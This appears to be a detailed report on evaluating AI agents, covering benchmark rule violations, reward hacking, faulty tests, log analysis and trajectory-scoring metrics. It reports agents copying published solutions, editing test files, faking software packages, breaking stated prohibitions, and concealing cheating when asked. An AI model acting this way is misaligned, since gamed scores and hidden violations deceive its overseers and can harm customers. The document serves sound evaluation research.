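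Violations are rarer in some settings. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer-management software, 165 tasks prohibit certain actions or changes. Across 2,640 attempts at these tasks, agents obeyed every prohibition in 2,408, violated at least one in the other 232, and passed every check in 1,764. If agents otherwise completed the task in all 232 attempts with a violation, corrupt successes would make up 232 of 1,996 completions, so their share is at most about 12%. BABA-Bench also requires agents to obtain permission and evidence before acting, while the compliance checks here cover only prohibitions, which may explain part of the difference.

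### Completion under policy

*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel et al., 2024) scores web agents on Completion under Policy (CuP), which is 1 if the agent completes a task without violating any policy and 0 otherwise. The benchmark attaches 3,057 policies to 375 browser tasks. One policy requires the agent to ask before deleting a record, and another forbids inventing missing data.

Three agents built on GPT-4o completed 24.3% of tasks on average, but their average completion under policy (CuP), which counts only completions that break no policy, was 15.0%. About 38% of completions therefore broke a policy. CuP fell from 18.2% on tasks with one policy to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while ordinary completion barely changed. These agents are old, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about current ones. CuP should still fall as policies are added, however, as long as each one is another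 chance to fail.

An agent can have a low CuP without ignoring its instructions, because the rules it was given may be ambiguous or missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on tasks with the rules made ambiguous or removed, but still graded them against the original rules. Compared with fully specified tasks, completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points, while compliance fell by 73.0 points. When no rule was stated, the agent could not have known that it was breaking one. An evaluator who finds a low CuP should check that the agent received the policy before blaming the model.

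### Do stronger models break fewer rules?

Models that succeed more often do not reliably break rules in a smaller share of their successful runs. In BABA-Bench, the four models that reached the required outcomes in fewer than 30% of their runs broke rules in 45% of those successful runs, compared with 25% for the other ten models combined. Among those ten, success rate and rule-breaking show no clear relationship. Claude Opus 5 succeeded most often, in 81.6% of runs, and broke a rule in 36% of its successful runs. GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded in 53.9% of runs and broke a rule in only 14% of them. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 succeeded in 61.7% and 54.6% of runs, and each broke a rule in 40% of its successful runs.

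Part of this may come from which cases each model completes. The share of completions with a violation rises from 11% in the easiest cases to 45% in the hardest, so a model that completes more hard cases can look worse even if it is no more likely to break a rule on any given case. The share of all runs that are both complete and compliant avoids this problem. On that measure, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 tie for first place at 52.5%, but Grok 4.6 broke rules in only 20% of its completions, so a company mainly concerned about violations would have reason to prefer it.

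A comparison within one model gives better evidence that capability helps. When Vasudevan and colleagues reduced Muse Spark 1.2's reasoning to the minimum, its completion rate dropped from 52.5% to 44.0%, but its rate of complete and compliant runs dropped from 44.0% to 17.0%. The share of completions with a violation therefore rose from 16% to 61%. When they gave the model full reasoning and a verified safe route, 97.2% of its runs were complete and compliant, so its main difficulty was finding such a route rather than following it.

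Very weak agents can look compliant because they rarely get far enough to do anything forbidden. The weakest agent in ST-WebAgentBench had the smallest gap between completion (12.8%) and CuP (10.3%), which Levy and colleagues attribute to how seldom it reached pages where the policies applied. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) describes a middle range of capability, in which a model can change a customer's data but does not reliably verify the customer's identity first. In CRM-Agent-Bench, the most compliant model ranked 14th of 16 overall.

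Greater capability also doesn't help an agent follow a rule when it has no access to the facts the rule depends on. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested this with ordinary office requests, such as sharing a folder that contains one restricted document. When the relevant facts were hidden, each model broke the policy in 54 to 59 of 60 risky cases.

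## How do shortcuts and faulty tests distort scores?

A shortcut lets an agent pass a test without doing what the tester wanted to measure, so the score overstates the agent's ability. Faulty tests can make the score too low by rejecting correct work. Evaluators can't detect either problem from the pass rate alone.

Researchers often call taking shortcuts "reward hacking". The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from numerical rewards and sometimes earns them in ways its developers did not intend.

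### Copied fixes on SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro is a set of coding tasks from the history of real software projects, and 731 of the tasks are public. The agent gets a description of a change and the code as it was before that change, and hidden tests grade what it writes. The projects' developers made these changes long ago, so their solutions are often on the public web. Some copies of the benchmark also included the solutions by accident, in the version history that came with the code.

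Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a 2026 audit in which the company Cursor checked 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 for this shortcut. An LLM judge read each task description and trajectory but was not told whether the run had passed. It concluded that the agent had found the solution on the web in 57% of runs and in the version history in 9%. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the solution instead of working it out.

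Cursor then closed both routes by removing the old version history and blocking the internet, except for sites that supply software packages, and ran the benchmark again. It did the same with its own model, Composer 2.5, and with a similar benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual.

| | Open environment | Sealed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5, SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
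| Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5, SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% |

The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on each benchmark. Because models differ in how often they copy, the shortcut also affects rankings. When Cursor tested 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, sealing the environment moved Composer 2.5 from ninth place to last.

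Cursor sells a coding tool and prefers private benchmarks such as its own CursorBench, so it may gain if customers distrust public ones. However, its own model's score fell the most on SWE-Bench Pro. Jain does not describe any human check of the judge's labels. Jain also notes that agents tried to cheat more often when the prompt told them to work without stopping.

### How much of the score depended on copying?

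Copied successes made up about 55% of all tasks (0.63 × 87.1%). If Opus 4.8 had been unable to solve any of those tasks without copying, its sealed score would have been about 32%, but it was 73.0%. If sealing did not affect the other runs, only about a quarter of the copied successes (14.1 of 55 percentage points) depended on copying. In the rest, the agent apparently looked up a fix that it could have worked out itself.

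The label "retrieved the fix" describes what the agent did. Finding out how it would have performed without the lookup takes an experiment, such as Cursor's second round of runs. Even that comparison is rough, because blocking the web also prevents legitimate uses like reading documentation.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a revision of the benchmark led by Scale AI, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for individual tasks. A frontier model had copied the official solution word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, which hosts the projects, the model solved 237 of these tasks again and failed the other 114, about a third. Some of the 114 would have failed on a second attempt even without the block, since results vary between runs, but chance probably does not explain most of them. In a separate repair of the benchmark that Dan and colleagues cite, 186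 of one model's passes became failures with the leaks blocked, while only 15 failures became passes.

### How common are shortcuts?

CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, searched its own past evaluations for cheating. It defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how it works in practice. According to CAISI's *Background* to the review, a solution counts as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model knew it was off limits.

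CAISI distinguishes two kinds of shortcuts. In solution contamination, the agent gets information that gives away the answer, as happened on SWE-Bench Pro. In grader gaming, the agent passes the automatic scoring without doing the task, for example by writing code that works only for the values in the tests.

Successful cheating was rare in most of these evaluations. CAISI found it in about 0.3% of runs on both Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and SWE-bench Verified, an older coding benchmark. The rate was 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench, where some agents disabled a server without using the software flaw the task was about. These rates are lower bounds because the search may have missed cases.

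CAISI found that unsuccessful attempts were much more common. For example, some agents edited the test files, but the harness restored the originals before grading. Such attempts are evidence of how the agent behaves, but they do not inflate its score.

CAISI's models, such as o3 and GPT-5, were older than Cursor's. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 passing runs, including many by newer models. They counted a violation only if the trajectory showed how the agent cheated, that it did so knowingly, and that the cheating was relevant to the grade. On SWE-Bench Pro, they found violations in these shares of the tasks that each model passed:

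| Anthropic models | Violations | OpenAI models | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 24% | GPT-5.1 | 2% |
| Fable 5 | 73% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% |
| Fable 5.1 | 11% | GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

On the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, the copying rate fell from 67% to 11%. The recent drop therefore isn't explained just by agents that stopped copying, failed the task and so dropped out of the count of passes. Because the runs differed in network access, the table can't be used to rank the models by honesty.

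The rates also depend on the benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, Luo and colleagues found violations in 1.5% of the tasks that Fable 5 passed and 13% of those that GPT-5.6 Sol passed. So an evaluator cannot assume that a rate measured for one model on one benchmark will hold for another model or benchmark.

Asking the agent whether it cheated is also unreliable. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity runs. The models did not consistently admit this when asked, and their visible reasoning often did not mention it. AISI staff therefore read transcripts by hand for all the capability results the institute publishes.

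### Tests that reject correct work

The clearest example of a score corrected upward comes from CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of published research by running its code. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. According to Anthropic, one of its researchers then found several faults. The grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", some task descriptions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. After these faults were fixed and the model was given a less constrained scaffold, it scored 95%.

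The agent changed as well as the test, so the 53-point rise does not measure grading error alone. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) attributes a 17% underestimate to the overly strict numerical grading, so much of the rise must have come from the other changes.

Anthropic also describes a grading fault in some tasks by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. The tasks asked agents to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only runs that exceeded it, so models that followed the instruction failed and did worse than models that ignored it.

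Faults can be common even in a widely used benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks are broken, and withdraws the company's earlier recommendation to use it. Some tests lower scores by checking for details that the instructions never mention, while others raise scores by covering so little of the requested change that an incomplete solution passes.

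Dan and colleagues describe a test with an unstated requirement. A program had to list installed applications, and the agents followed the instructions and reported "Sample.app". The hidden test required "Sample" because the official solution removed the ".app" ending. No run passed until the engineers added the missing detail to the instructions. All five systems they tested then solved the task.

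Faulty tests can also give an advantage to agents that copy. The official solution passes even an unfair test, because the test was written with that solution in mind. An agent that copies it will therefore pass where a correct solution of its own might fail. Sealing a benchmark without repairing its tests can thus push the score below the agent's true ability, so Cursor's 73.0% may be too low. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks with the network closed and the faulty tasks repaired or removed, but it is a newer model than the one Cursor tested.

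Such faults can sometimes be found without trajectories. Dan and colleagues first had an LLM agent compare each task's instructions, tests and official solution, and a human auditor reviewed its flags. This step identified 161 suspicious tasks. An LLM judge then read trajectories and test logs from four agent setups to find out why runs had failed. It flagged 54 tasks, of which 39 were new, about a fifth of the 200 flagged in total. Engineers later left 43 of the 200 unchanged. In most of the new cases, the test rejected a reasonable solution from a capable agent, a fault that is hard to foresee from the task materials alone.

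### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found in its logs

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs. They then used an LLM judge to search the logs of four benchmarks for specific behaviours.

The judge found that scores were distorted both upward and downward. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, agents came across the published answers in eight cases, although some did not use them. On CORE-Bench, some agents wrote plausible numbers into the code instead of running it. But in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three of the benchmarks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file.

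Some agents failed because their instructions contradicted each other. AssistantBench's instructions were to leave the answer blank if they could not find the information, but the scaffold's were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Agents that tried to follow both sometimes wrote an explanation of why they had no answer, which the grader marked wrong.

The most serious discovery concerned τ-bench, whose official repository includes an agent with worked examples in its prompt. Log analysis showed that these examples included tasks from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent, and they discarded all of its results. The scaffold had supplied the answers without the agent looking for a shortcut. A careful reader of the example file could have found the leak before the first run.

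The logs also showed that some failures were far more costly than others. One agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. τ-bench scores such a run zero, the same as a run in which the agent declines to make a booking.

### The argument that log analysis is necessary

Kirgis and colleagues argue from cases like these that nobody should trust an agent's score until someone has examined the logs. By logs they mean the trajectory together with everything the agent received at the start and the grader's decision at the end. They describe three threats to a score:

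- Internal validity: the score may not reflect the agent's ability, because of shortcuts or faulty grading.
- External validity: the ability may not carry over from the test to real use.
- Safety: a good score may conceal harmful or forbidden actions, as in a corrupt success.

Their four principles are meant to keep log analysis from becoming a hunt for anecdotes:

1. Decide what the analysis is for. In a search for a rare, dangerous action, false alarms matter little because people can check them by hand. To estimate how often something happens, the judge must make few errors of either kind.
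2. Make sure that the log contains what the question requires. A judge cannot tell whether an agent broke the rules without seeing the rules.
3. Write an explicit rubric and compare the resulting labels with human labels, preferably on runs that played no part in writing it.
4. Check how often each label occurs in successful and failed runs, and do not claim a cause without an experiment.

Kapoor and colleagues' data show why the fourth principle matters. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, a failed tool call occurred in 98% of the runs that solved no part of the task and in 100% of the other runs, so the presence of a failed call does not explain the failures. On CORE-Bench, obstacles in the environment occurred in 40% of failed runs and 11% of successful ones, which is better evidence that they mattered. Even so, a run might still fail on a later error if an obstacle were removed,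 and Kapoor and colleagues did not have the budget to replay the runs with each error corrected.

Kirgis and colleagues applied their principles to the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, using runs by 13 models. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that more capable agents failed more often, and had LLM judges assess whether the agents were at fault. After checking each task by hand, they concluded that 25 were flawed. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight others had errors in the database or the grading.

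Removing the flawed tasks raised average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. The flawed tasks made up half of the set, so the average on them must have been about 1.6%. They were plausibly close to impossible for an agent that followed the policy. Amazon researchers independently reviewed the tasks and flagged 24, 20 of which were among these flawed tasks.

The correction has two weaknesses. Kirgis and colleagues removed the flawed tasks instead of repairing them, so the claim that pass^5 was understated by nearly half depends on the flawed tasks, once repaired, being about as hard as the sound ones. They also applied their rubric only to failed runs, so the 40.0% still includes any corrupt successes. A developer who reads only its own model's failures will introduce the same bias.

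A second analysis concerns external validity and uses 13 of the sound tasks, in which the simulated customer presses for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their pass^5 scores were similar. τ-bench's result check usually catches a forbidden refund, but the logs also show why the model failed. That would matter to an airline whose customers argue more often than the simulated ones.

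Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that make log-analysis software, including Transluce, whose tool they used. They don't claim that log analysis is sufficient, and accept that the LLM judges it relies on also make mistakes.

### Would better test environments be enough?

The main objection to monitoring agents for exploits is that evaluators should fix the test instead. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks must be secure by design. It notes that monitoring works only after an agent has cheated, costs money on every run, and relies on unreliable detectors.

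Wang and colleagues' tool, BenchJack, is an agent that searches a benchmark's code for loopholes and tries to get the highest score without solving any tasks. It achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks. In a second experiment, they alternated between attacking and repairing four benchmarks that had no fatal design flaws. The share of tasks that BenchJack could exploit fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and it reached zero on two of the benchmarks within three rounds.

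This is good evidence that evaluators can remove many loopholes before any agent uses them, but it does not show how inaccurate existing scores are. BenchJack could pass almost every task in SWE-bench Verified by cheating, yet CAISI found that agents had done so in about 0.3% of runs. A benchmark that withstands BenchJack may still have a loophole that a more capable agent will find.

Experience with SWE-Bench Pro suggests that shortcuts do distort scores. After Dan and colleagues cut off internet access, some agents that could not download a software package made a fake one. The fakes passed when the tests ran in the agent's own environment. Dan and colleagues now copy only the submitted code into a fresh environment and test it there, which excludes any fake outside the submission. This would not exclude a fake inside the submission, so they also inspect the submitted code and scan the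 trajectories.

Luo and colleagues repaired a benchmark task to block a shortcut recorded in an earlier run. Replaying that run confirmed that the shortcut no longer worked, but the same hidden information was still accessible by another route. The team therefore runs new agents on each repaired task and audits the passes again. After the final repairs, no attempt reached the hidden information and every pass was legitimate, but the team tested this in only three case studies.

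In both cases the lasting fix was a better environment or a better check of the result, and the trajectories helped show where one was needed. Scores can sometimes reveal a problem too. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe a model in training at the company Poolside that gained 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend, without a similar gain on other benchmarks. The jump made the staff suspicious, and they traced it to version history left in the task files. A shortcut that raises a score by only one or two points would not stand out like this. For its published results, Poolside removed the leak and also checked its runs for cheating, according to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026).

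Kirgis and colleagues also answer the more basic objection that an agent that gets the right result by an unexpected route has still succeeded. A benchmark is supposed to predict performance on other tasks, and an agent that copies a published fix can't do the same for a new bug, which has none. The objection may hold for a user who wants one bug fixed and doesn't mind where the fix comes from.

Blocking internet access makes a test less realistic when the real job requires the open web. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends different rules for different tests. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations entirely offline, but it lets agents in cybersecurity evaluations install packages and visit approved sites because they have legitimate reasons to do so. The more access a test allows, the more evaluators need the trajectories to tell whether an agent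 did research or copied an answer.

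## How can a sequence of tool calls be scored?

Few evaluators have time to read every trajectory, so most turn the sequence of tool calls into a score. They can compare the calls with a reference trajectory, have a language model judge them without one, test whether the environment accepts each call, or add up what the run cost. These methods catch different faults, as another run in the kettle shop illustrates. This time the customer has given the order number, 1182, and the agent takes a detour:

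| Step | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | find order 1182 | one kettle, $60 |
| 2 | find order 1182 | same as step 1 |
| 3 | check eligibility of order 1128 | rejected, no such order |
| 4 | check eligibility of order 1182 | qualifies |
| 5 | pay $60 for order 1182 | paid |
| 6 | confirm order 1182 | email sent |

The end state is correct, with one $60 refund and one email. Before reaching it, the agent repeated a lookup and swapped two digits of the order number.

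### Comparison with a reference trajectory

A reference trajectory is a sequence of steps that the tester writes in advance. For this task it contains the four calls of the proper run (find, check, pay, confirm), each for order 1182. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* defines five ways to compare a run with it:

- Exact match is 1 if the run makes the same calls in the same order and no others.
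- In-order match is 1 if the run contains all the reference calls in the reference order, whatever else it contains.
- Any-order match is 1 if the run contains all the reference calls in any order.
- Precision is the share of the run's calls that match the reference.
- Recall is the share of the reference calls that the run contains.

The table applies them to the detour run, three of the earlier kettle runs, and two new runs that make the usual four calls in a different order.

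| Run | Calls | Exact | In-order | Any-order | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the proper run | find, check, pay, confirm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, no eligibility check | find, pay, confirm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| C, payment error | find, check, pay, confirm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Detour | the six calls above | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Lookups swapped | check, find, pay, confirm | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
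| Late check | find, pay, check, confirm | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Run C gets full marks although the customer received no money, because these scores compare only the calls, not what the tools returned. *AuditKIT* (2026), an evaluation toolkit, similarly warns that a list of calls does not show whether the agent used the results.

The run with swapped lookups is valid because both lookups need only the order number and can happen in either order, but exact match and in-order match both fail it. The late-check run breaks company policy because the agent pays before checking. The two runs get the same five scores, so no combination of them can distinguish the valid run from the forbidden one.

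LangChain, which makes software for building agents, suggests strict matching when the order of calls is itself a requirement, such as a policy lookup before the agent authorises an action. Strict matching would catch the late check, but it would also fail the run with the swapped lookups. A narrower rule that requires a successful eligibility check for an order before any payment for it avoids this problem. Code can test that rule on every run in the table, and only run B and the late-check run fail it. The wider argument against prescribing an agent's path is discussed under "When is checking the result enough?".

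Metrics with the same name can also be calculated differently. Google's precision counts every call in the run that appears in the reference, so the repeated lookup would count and the detour run would score 5/6. The table gives 0.67 because it pairs each reference call with at most one call in the run. *BADGER* (2026), an evaluation framework for company agents, defines "tool recall" as 1 if every expected tool appears and 0 otherwise, which Google would call an any-order match on tool names. A precision or recall figure is therefore hard to interpret without its formula.

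### Were the arguments correct?

A call consists of a tool name and its arguments, and a metric can compare only the names or both. In one of Google's examples, the reference call turns off device 2, but the agent's call turns off device 3. Comparing only the tool names would give this run a perfect score.

*AuditKIT* lets testers choose how strict to be. They can require identical arguments, allow extra arguments beyond those in the reference, or compare only the tool names. They can also supply their own rule, which helps with free text such as the wording of an email. *T1-Bench* (2026) computes precision and recall separately for tool names and arguments. A run passes only if it reproduces every reference call, argument and tool output, but extra calls don't count against it, so the detour run would pass.

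He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *TRAJECT-Bench*, built a large test around such scores. It has 1,228 tools from real online services and 5,670 requests in ten areas such as travel and finance. Many requests come in two versions with the same reference trajectory. The simple version spells out what to look up, and the hard version only hints at it ("hotels with good record" instead of a request to sort by review score). These are some of the results on requests whose calls do not depend on each other:

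| Model, version | Exact match (names) | Share of reference tools called | Arguments correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4, simple | 0.846 | 0.855 | 0.839 | 0.905 |
| Claude 4, hard | 0.445 | 0.668 | 0.794 | 0.517 |
| Claude 3.7, hard | 0.135 | 0.554 | 0.603 | 0.246 |
| GPT-5 mini, hard | 0.155 | 0.589 | 0.626 | 0.380 |

The models are old, but the scores still show what each metric adds. An accuracy of 0.517 alone would not reveal that Claude 4 mostly failed on the hard requests by choosing the wrong set of tools, and that it filled in the arguments fairly well.

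GPT-5 mini answered 38% of the hard requests correctly but chose the exact set of tools for only 15.5%. So for at least 22.5% of the requests, it reached a correct answer with a different set of tools, which exact match counts as a failure. Some of these answers may have come from knowledge the model gained in training, which He and colleagues mention as a reason not to rely on final answers. In other cases, the model may have made an extra call or used a valid alternative.

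An argument score can be misleadingly high when an agent calls few of the required tools. In the original benchmark, the score covers only the reference tools that the agent called, which is why Claude 3.7's argument score (0.603) can exceed its share of tools called (0.554). An agent that calls one of four required tools with the right arguments would score 100%. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) revises this score to usage recall, the share of all reference calls that the agent reproduced with the right arguments, which would be 25% in this example. It also adds discovery recall for agents that must search for tools before using them. A developer can then see whether the agent never found the tool, found it but didn't call it, or called it with the wrong arguments.

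### Which orders matter?

If a task needs five independent calls, the agent can make them in 5! = 120 orders, and a strict comparison accepts only one. He and colleagues avoided this by storing independent calls as an unordered set. They used an ordered reference only for requests in which one tool's output becomes the next tool's input. They also removed tools with duplicate functions, so that two different tools could rarely do the same job. A benchmark designer can choose the tools, but a company testing an agent on its own software usually has to accept the ones it has.

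*GRAFT* (2026) checks transitions between tools instead of comparing whole paths. Its edge legality rate is the share of consecutive call pairs that a graph of tool dependencies permits. The score needs no reference path, but checking only consecutive calls can't enforce every rule. In the run with swapped lookups, the agent pays directly after finding the order, so the graph must permit that transition. Run B, which has no eligibility check, then also contains only permitted transitions and gets a perfect score.

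The order of calls in a list can also hide a problem when an agent makes several calls in one turn. Suppose the agent sends the eligibility check and the payment together. The check comes first in the list, but the agent commits to the payment before it has the answer. *AuditKIT*'s parallel precision score falls in such cases, when an agent groups calls that the reference places in separate turns. Its parallel recall score falls when the agent makes independent calls one at a time, which is slower but can still be correct.

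The tester can also list several valid routes. *AuditKIT* then picks the route that best fits the run and computes every score against it. This works when there are a few known alternatives, but the agent may still find a valid route that isn't on the list.

Benchmarks reject valid runs in practice. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts review 496 runs on four families of tool-calling benchmarks. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 runs (18.5%). Some of these disagreements came from "trajectory lock-in", in which a benchmark accepts only its scripted path. Others came from wrong answer keys and mistakes by LLM judges.

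### TRACE: judging a trajectory without a reference

*Beyond the Final Answer* (ICML 2026) introduces TRACE, a method that needs no reference trajectory. It stores each call's tool, input and output in an "evidence bank", which an LLM judge then uses to score three things.

Efficiency measures how much of the evidence the agent needed. After a run with a correct answer, the judge picks the smallest subset of the evidence that is enough to deduce that answer:

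efficiency = pieces of necessary evidence / all pieces of evidence

If the judge keeps the four useful results of the detour run, efficiency is 4/6, or 0.67.

The hallucination rate is the share of steps in which the agent's written reasoning goes beyond the evidence collected so far. Suppose the agent, before paying, writes that the kettle arrived nine days ago, although neither the customer nor any tool has given a date. The run has seven steps including the final message, so its hallucination rate is 1/7, or 0.14. TRACE also counts facts that the model remembers from training as hallucinations, even if they are true.

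Adaptivity measures how the agent responds in the step after a tool fails. The agent scores 1 if it acknowledges the failure and tries something sensible, and 0 if it repeats the same call or gets stuck. The detour run scores 1 because the agent corrected the order number.

The efficiency formula can penalize required steps when the task is to act rather than answer a question. The payment result is enough to deduce "I have refunded $60", so a judge that applied the definition literally would count the required eligibility check as waste and rate run B as more efficient than the proper run. TRACE also compares the evidence only with the path the agent took, so a long path can score 1 if each step depends on the one before, even if a much shorter path existed.

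### How accurate is TRACE?

Kim and colleagues, who developed TRACE, built trajectories with known flaws to test the judge. They started from correct solutions in two benchmarks, GTA and m&m's, in which agents use tools on images and text. GPT-4o listed other valid orders for the steps, then inserted unnecessary calls, unsupported reasoning and recoveries from unavailable tools. This produced 761 trajectories from GTA and 735 from m&m's. The m&m's trajectories contain no written reasoning, so they can be scored only for efficiency.

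The comparison was a judge with the same model but the plain transcript instead of the evidence bank. Each pair of numbers gives the percentage accuracy of the plain judge, then of TRACE:

| Judge model | Efficiency, GTA | Hallucination, GTA | Adaptivity, GTA | Efficiency, m&m's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.1 → 94.6 | 89.7 → 95.2 | 98.8 → 99.6 | 86.1 → 85.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.5 → 94.2 | 94.4 → 95.4 | 98.0 → 97.0 | 84.4 → 86.1 |
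| o3-mini | 90.2 → 94.1 | 94.7 → 94.7 | 96.6 → 96.9 | 88.1 → 88.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.6 → 90.0 | 89.0 → 96.0 | 98.2 → 98.3 | 86.5 → 87.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.7 → 70.5 | 89.6 → 93.8 | 79.0 → 85.3 | 44.6 → 64.1 |

The evidence bank clearly helped with efficiency on GTA, but on m&m's it made little difference except for the smallest model. TRACE also handled alternative orders well. When correct, efficient trajectories differed only in order, TRACE with Claude Sonnet 4 gave them an average efficiency score of 98.7 out of 100 (standard deviation 1.3). PIPA, an earlier method that checks whether each step is consistent with the last, averaged 77.3 (standard deviation 10.0).

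These accuracies probably overstate how well TRACE works on real runs. The GTA accuracies are calculated per step, and most steps may be sound. In a five-step run with one hallucination, a judge that never flags anything would be 80% accurate. The test set also includes only trajectories that three language models all judged valid, which probably removed many of the difficult cases. A person checked samples of those judgements and agreed with 98.8% of them, but the test set still excludes the cases that the models disagreed about.

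In a test of real agents on GTA, TRACE gave different scores to three models with almost the same accuracy. The scores below are averages over four judges, and a higher hallucination score means fewer hallucinations.

| Agent | Accuracy | Efficiency | Hallucination score | Adaptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B | 0.520 | 0.944 | 0.951 | 0.797 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.528 | 0.933 | 0.978 | 0.806 |
| o3-mini | 0.526 | 0.938 | 0.994 | 0.625 |

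The paper concludes that Qwen is more efficient than GPT-4.1, but the gap is only 0.011, while the four judges' scores for GPT-4.1 range from 0.896 to 0.966. The adaptivity gap is larger but may rest on few cases. The four judges' scores for o3-mini are all multiples of 1/22, which suggests that o3-mini encountered only about 22 failed tools.

TRACE scores also need to be read alongside an outcome score. Mistral 7B had an accuracy of 1.5% but the best hallucination score of all nine agents, 0.999, because it usually gave up.

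### Did the environment accept every call?

Some faults can be detected without a reference or an LLM judge, because the environment rejects the call. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) bases a set of metrics on this. A call is executable if the tool exists, the arguments have the right form, the values it refers to are available, its preconditions hold and the environment accepts it. A prefix, meaning the first k calls of a run, is executable if every call in it is. Code checks this by replaying the calls.

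For a run with T calls, the metrics are:

- First-error depth (FED) is the position of the first call that is not executable, or T + 1 if there is none.
- The prefix executability curve, PEC(k), is the share of all runs with a FED greater than k. These runs have made at least k calls without an error.
- The trajectory executability rate (TER) is the share of runs with no error at all.
- The recovery rate is the share of runs with an error that still succeed at the task.

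In the detour run, the third of six calls fails, so the run's FED is 3. The run counts towards PEC(1) and PEC(2) but not towards PEC(3) or later points. It doesn't count towards TER, and it counts as a recovery.

FED depends on the length of the run. The proper run has four valid calls and a FED of 5, while run D would have a FED of 41 if all forty of its calls were valid, even though 36 of them were useless. Run length also affects the curve, which falls when a run ends as well as when a call fails. Rezaeian and colleagues therefore also report the average of (FED − 1)/T, which is 1 for any error-free run and 2/6 for the detour run.

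In these runs, executability and reference matching each detect a problem that the other misses. In run C, the payment tool returned an error, so FED was 3, but all five reference scores were perfect. In run B, the payment tool accepted the call, so the run was fully executable, but its recall was 0.75. If the shop's payment tool rejected orders without an eligibility check, run B's payment would also fail the executability test.

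### Success with and without errors

These metrics divide an agent's success rate into two parts. Let q be the TER, s the success rate of error-free runs and r the recovery rate. Every run is either error-free or not, so:

P(success) = qs + (1 − q)r

Rezaeian and colleagues give an extreme example. An agent based on Llama 4 Maverick attempted 200 tasks, made no invalid calls in 10 of them and succeeded in all 10. It made at least one in the other 190 and still succeeded in 138. So q = 0.05, s = 1 and r = 138/190, or about 0.726:

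0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.726 = 0.74

The agent's 74% success rate looks respectable, but 93% of its successes came after an invalid call.

These tasks came from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a test of whether models call software functions correctly. On the same 200 tasks, Rezaeian and colleagues compared four ways of running GPT-5.4:

| Method | Final success | TER | Runs with an error | Recovery rate |
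|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts step by step without a plan | 0.61 | 0.69 | 61 | 0.00 |
| Writes a plan but need not follow it | 0.78 | 0.78 | 44 | 0.00 |
| Follows an unchecked plan | 0.94 | 0.47 | 106 | 0.88 |
| Follows a plan that a verifier has checked | 0.94 | 0.94 | 12 | 0.00 |

The verifier is a language model that looks for missing tools, wrong arguments and unmet preconditions before the agent acts. It sends a faulty plan back for revision, and the planner can submit up to five versions.

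The last two methods would rank equally if scored only on their final results. But the agent with the unchecked plan made an invalid call in more than half of its runs, and in 23% of runs its first call was invalid. With a checked plan, every successful run was error-free. Since the agent usually recovered from its errors without the check, whether the check is worth the extra computation depends on the consequences of an error.

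### What does a rejected call cost?

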